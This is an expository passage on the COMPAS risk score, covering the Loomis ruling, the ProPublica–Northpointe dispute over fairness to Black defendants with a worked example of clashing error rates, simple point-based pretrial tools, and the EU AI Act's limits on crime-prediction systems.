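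In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the information behind his COMPAS score, which came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire. But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the score must include a warning that its weights are secret, that it relies on data about groups, that nobody had validated it for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority defendants. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

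A defendant who checks the inputs may find a wrong date of birth or somebody else's conviction, but can't tell whether the error affected the score without knowing the model's weights. Imitating COMPAS doesn't supply that information either, since Fisher and colleagues could estimate only a range for how much it relies on race and sex.

The best-known dispute about COMPAS was over whether its scores were fair to Black defendants, not over feature attributions. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

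Both can be true if the groups reoffend at different recorded rates. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people reoffend in one group and 300 of 1,000 in another. In each group, a tool flags 60% of those who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. The tool wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend in the first group (40%), but only 120 of the 700 in the second (17%). Caraker and colleagues compare their theorem with the general proofs of this conflict by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and co-workers. Feature attributions could not have settled the dispute, because the disagreement was about which kind of error a fair tool should equalise.

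Evidence from neural networks applies to these tools only indirectly, because many are simple scores. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, adds up points for nine published factors, so a defendant's lawyer can work out exactly what each one contributed. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the COMPAS score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five inputs, without giving the weights. A random seed has no effect on a fixed table of points. The table's designers could perhaps have chosen other factors and weights that predicted equally well, as in Breiman's regressions, but nobody can use experiments on networks to estimate how often those choices would change a defendant's main factor. The same caution applies to lenders that use scorecards or don't disclose what they use.

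Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It classes other tools for predicting reoffending as high-risk. Loomis had no comparable protection. He could check only the facts that went into his risk score, while the customer in Vienna who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract could have a regulator or court examine the secret formula and decide how much of it to show her.
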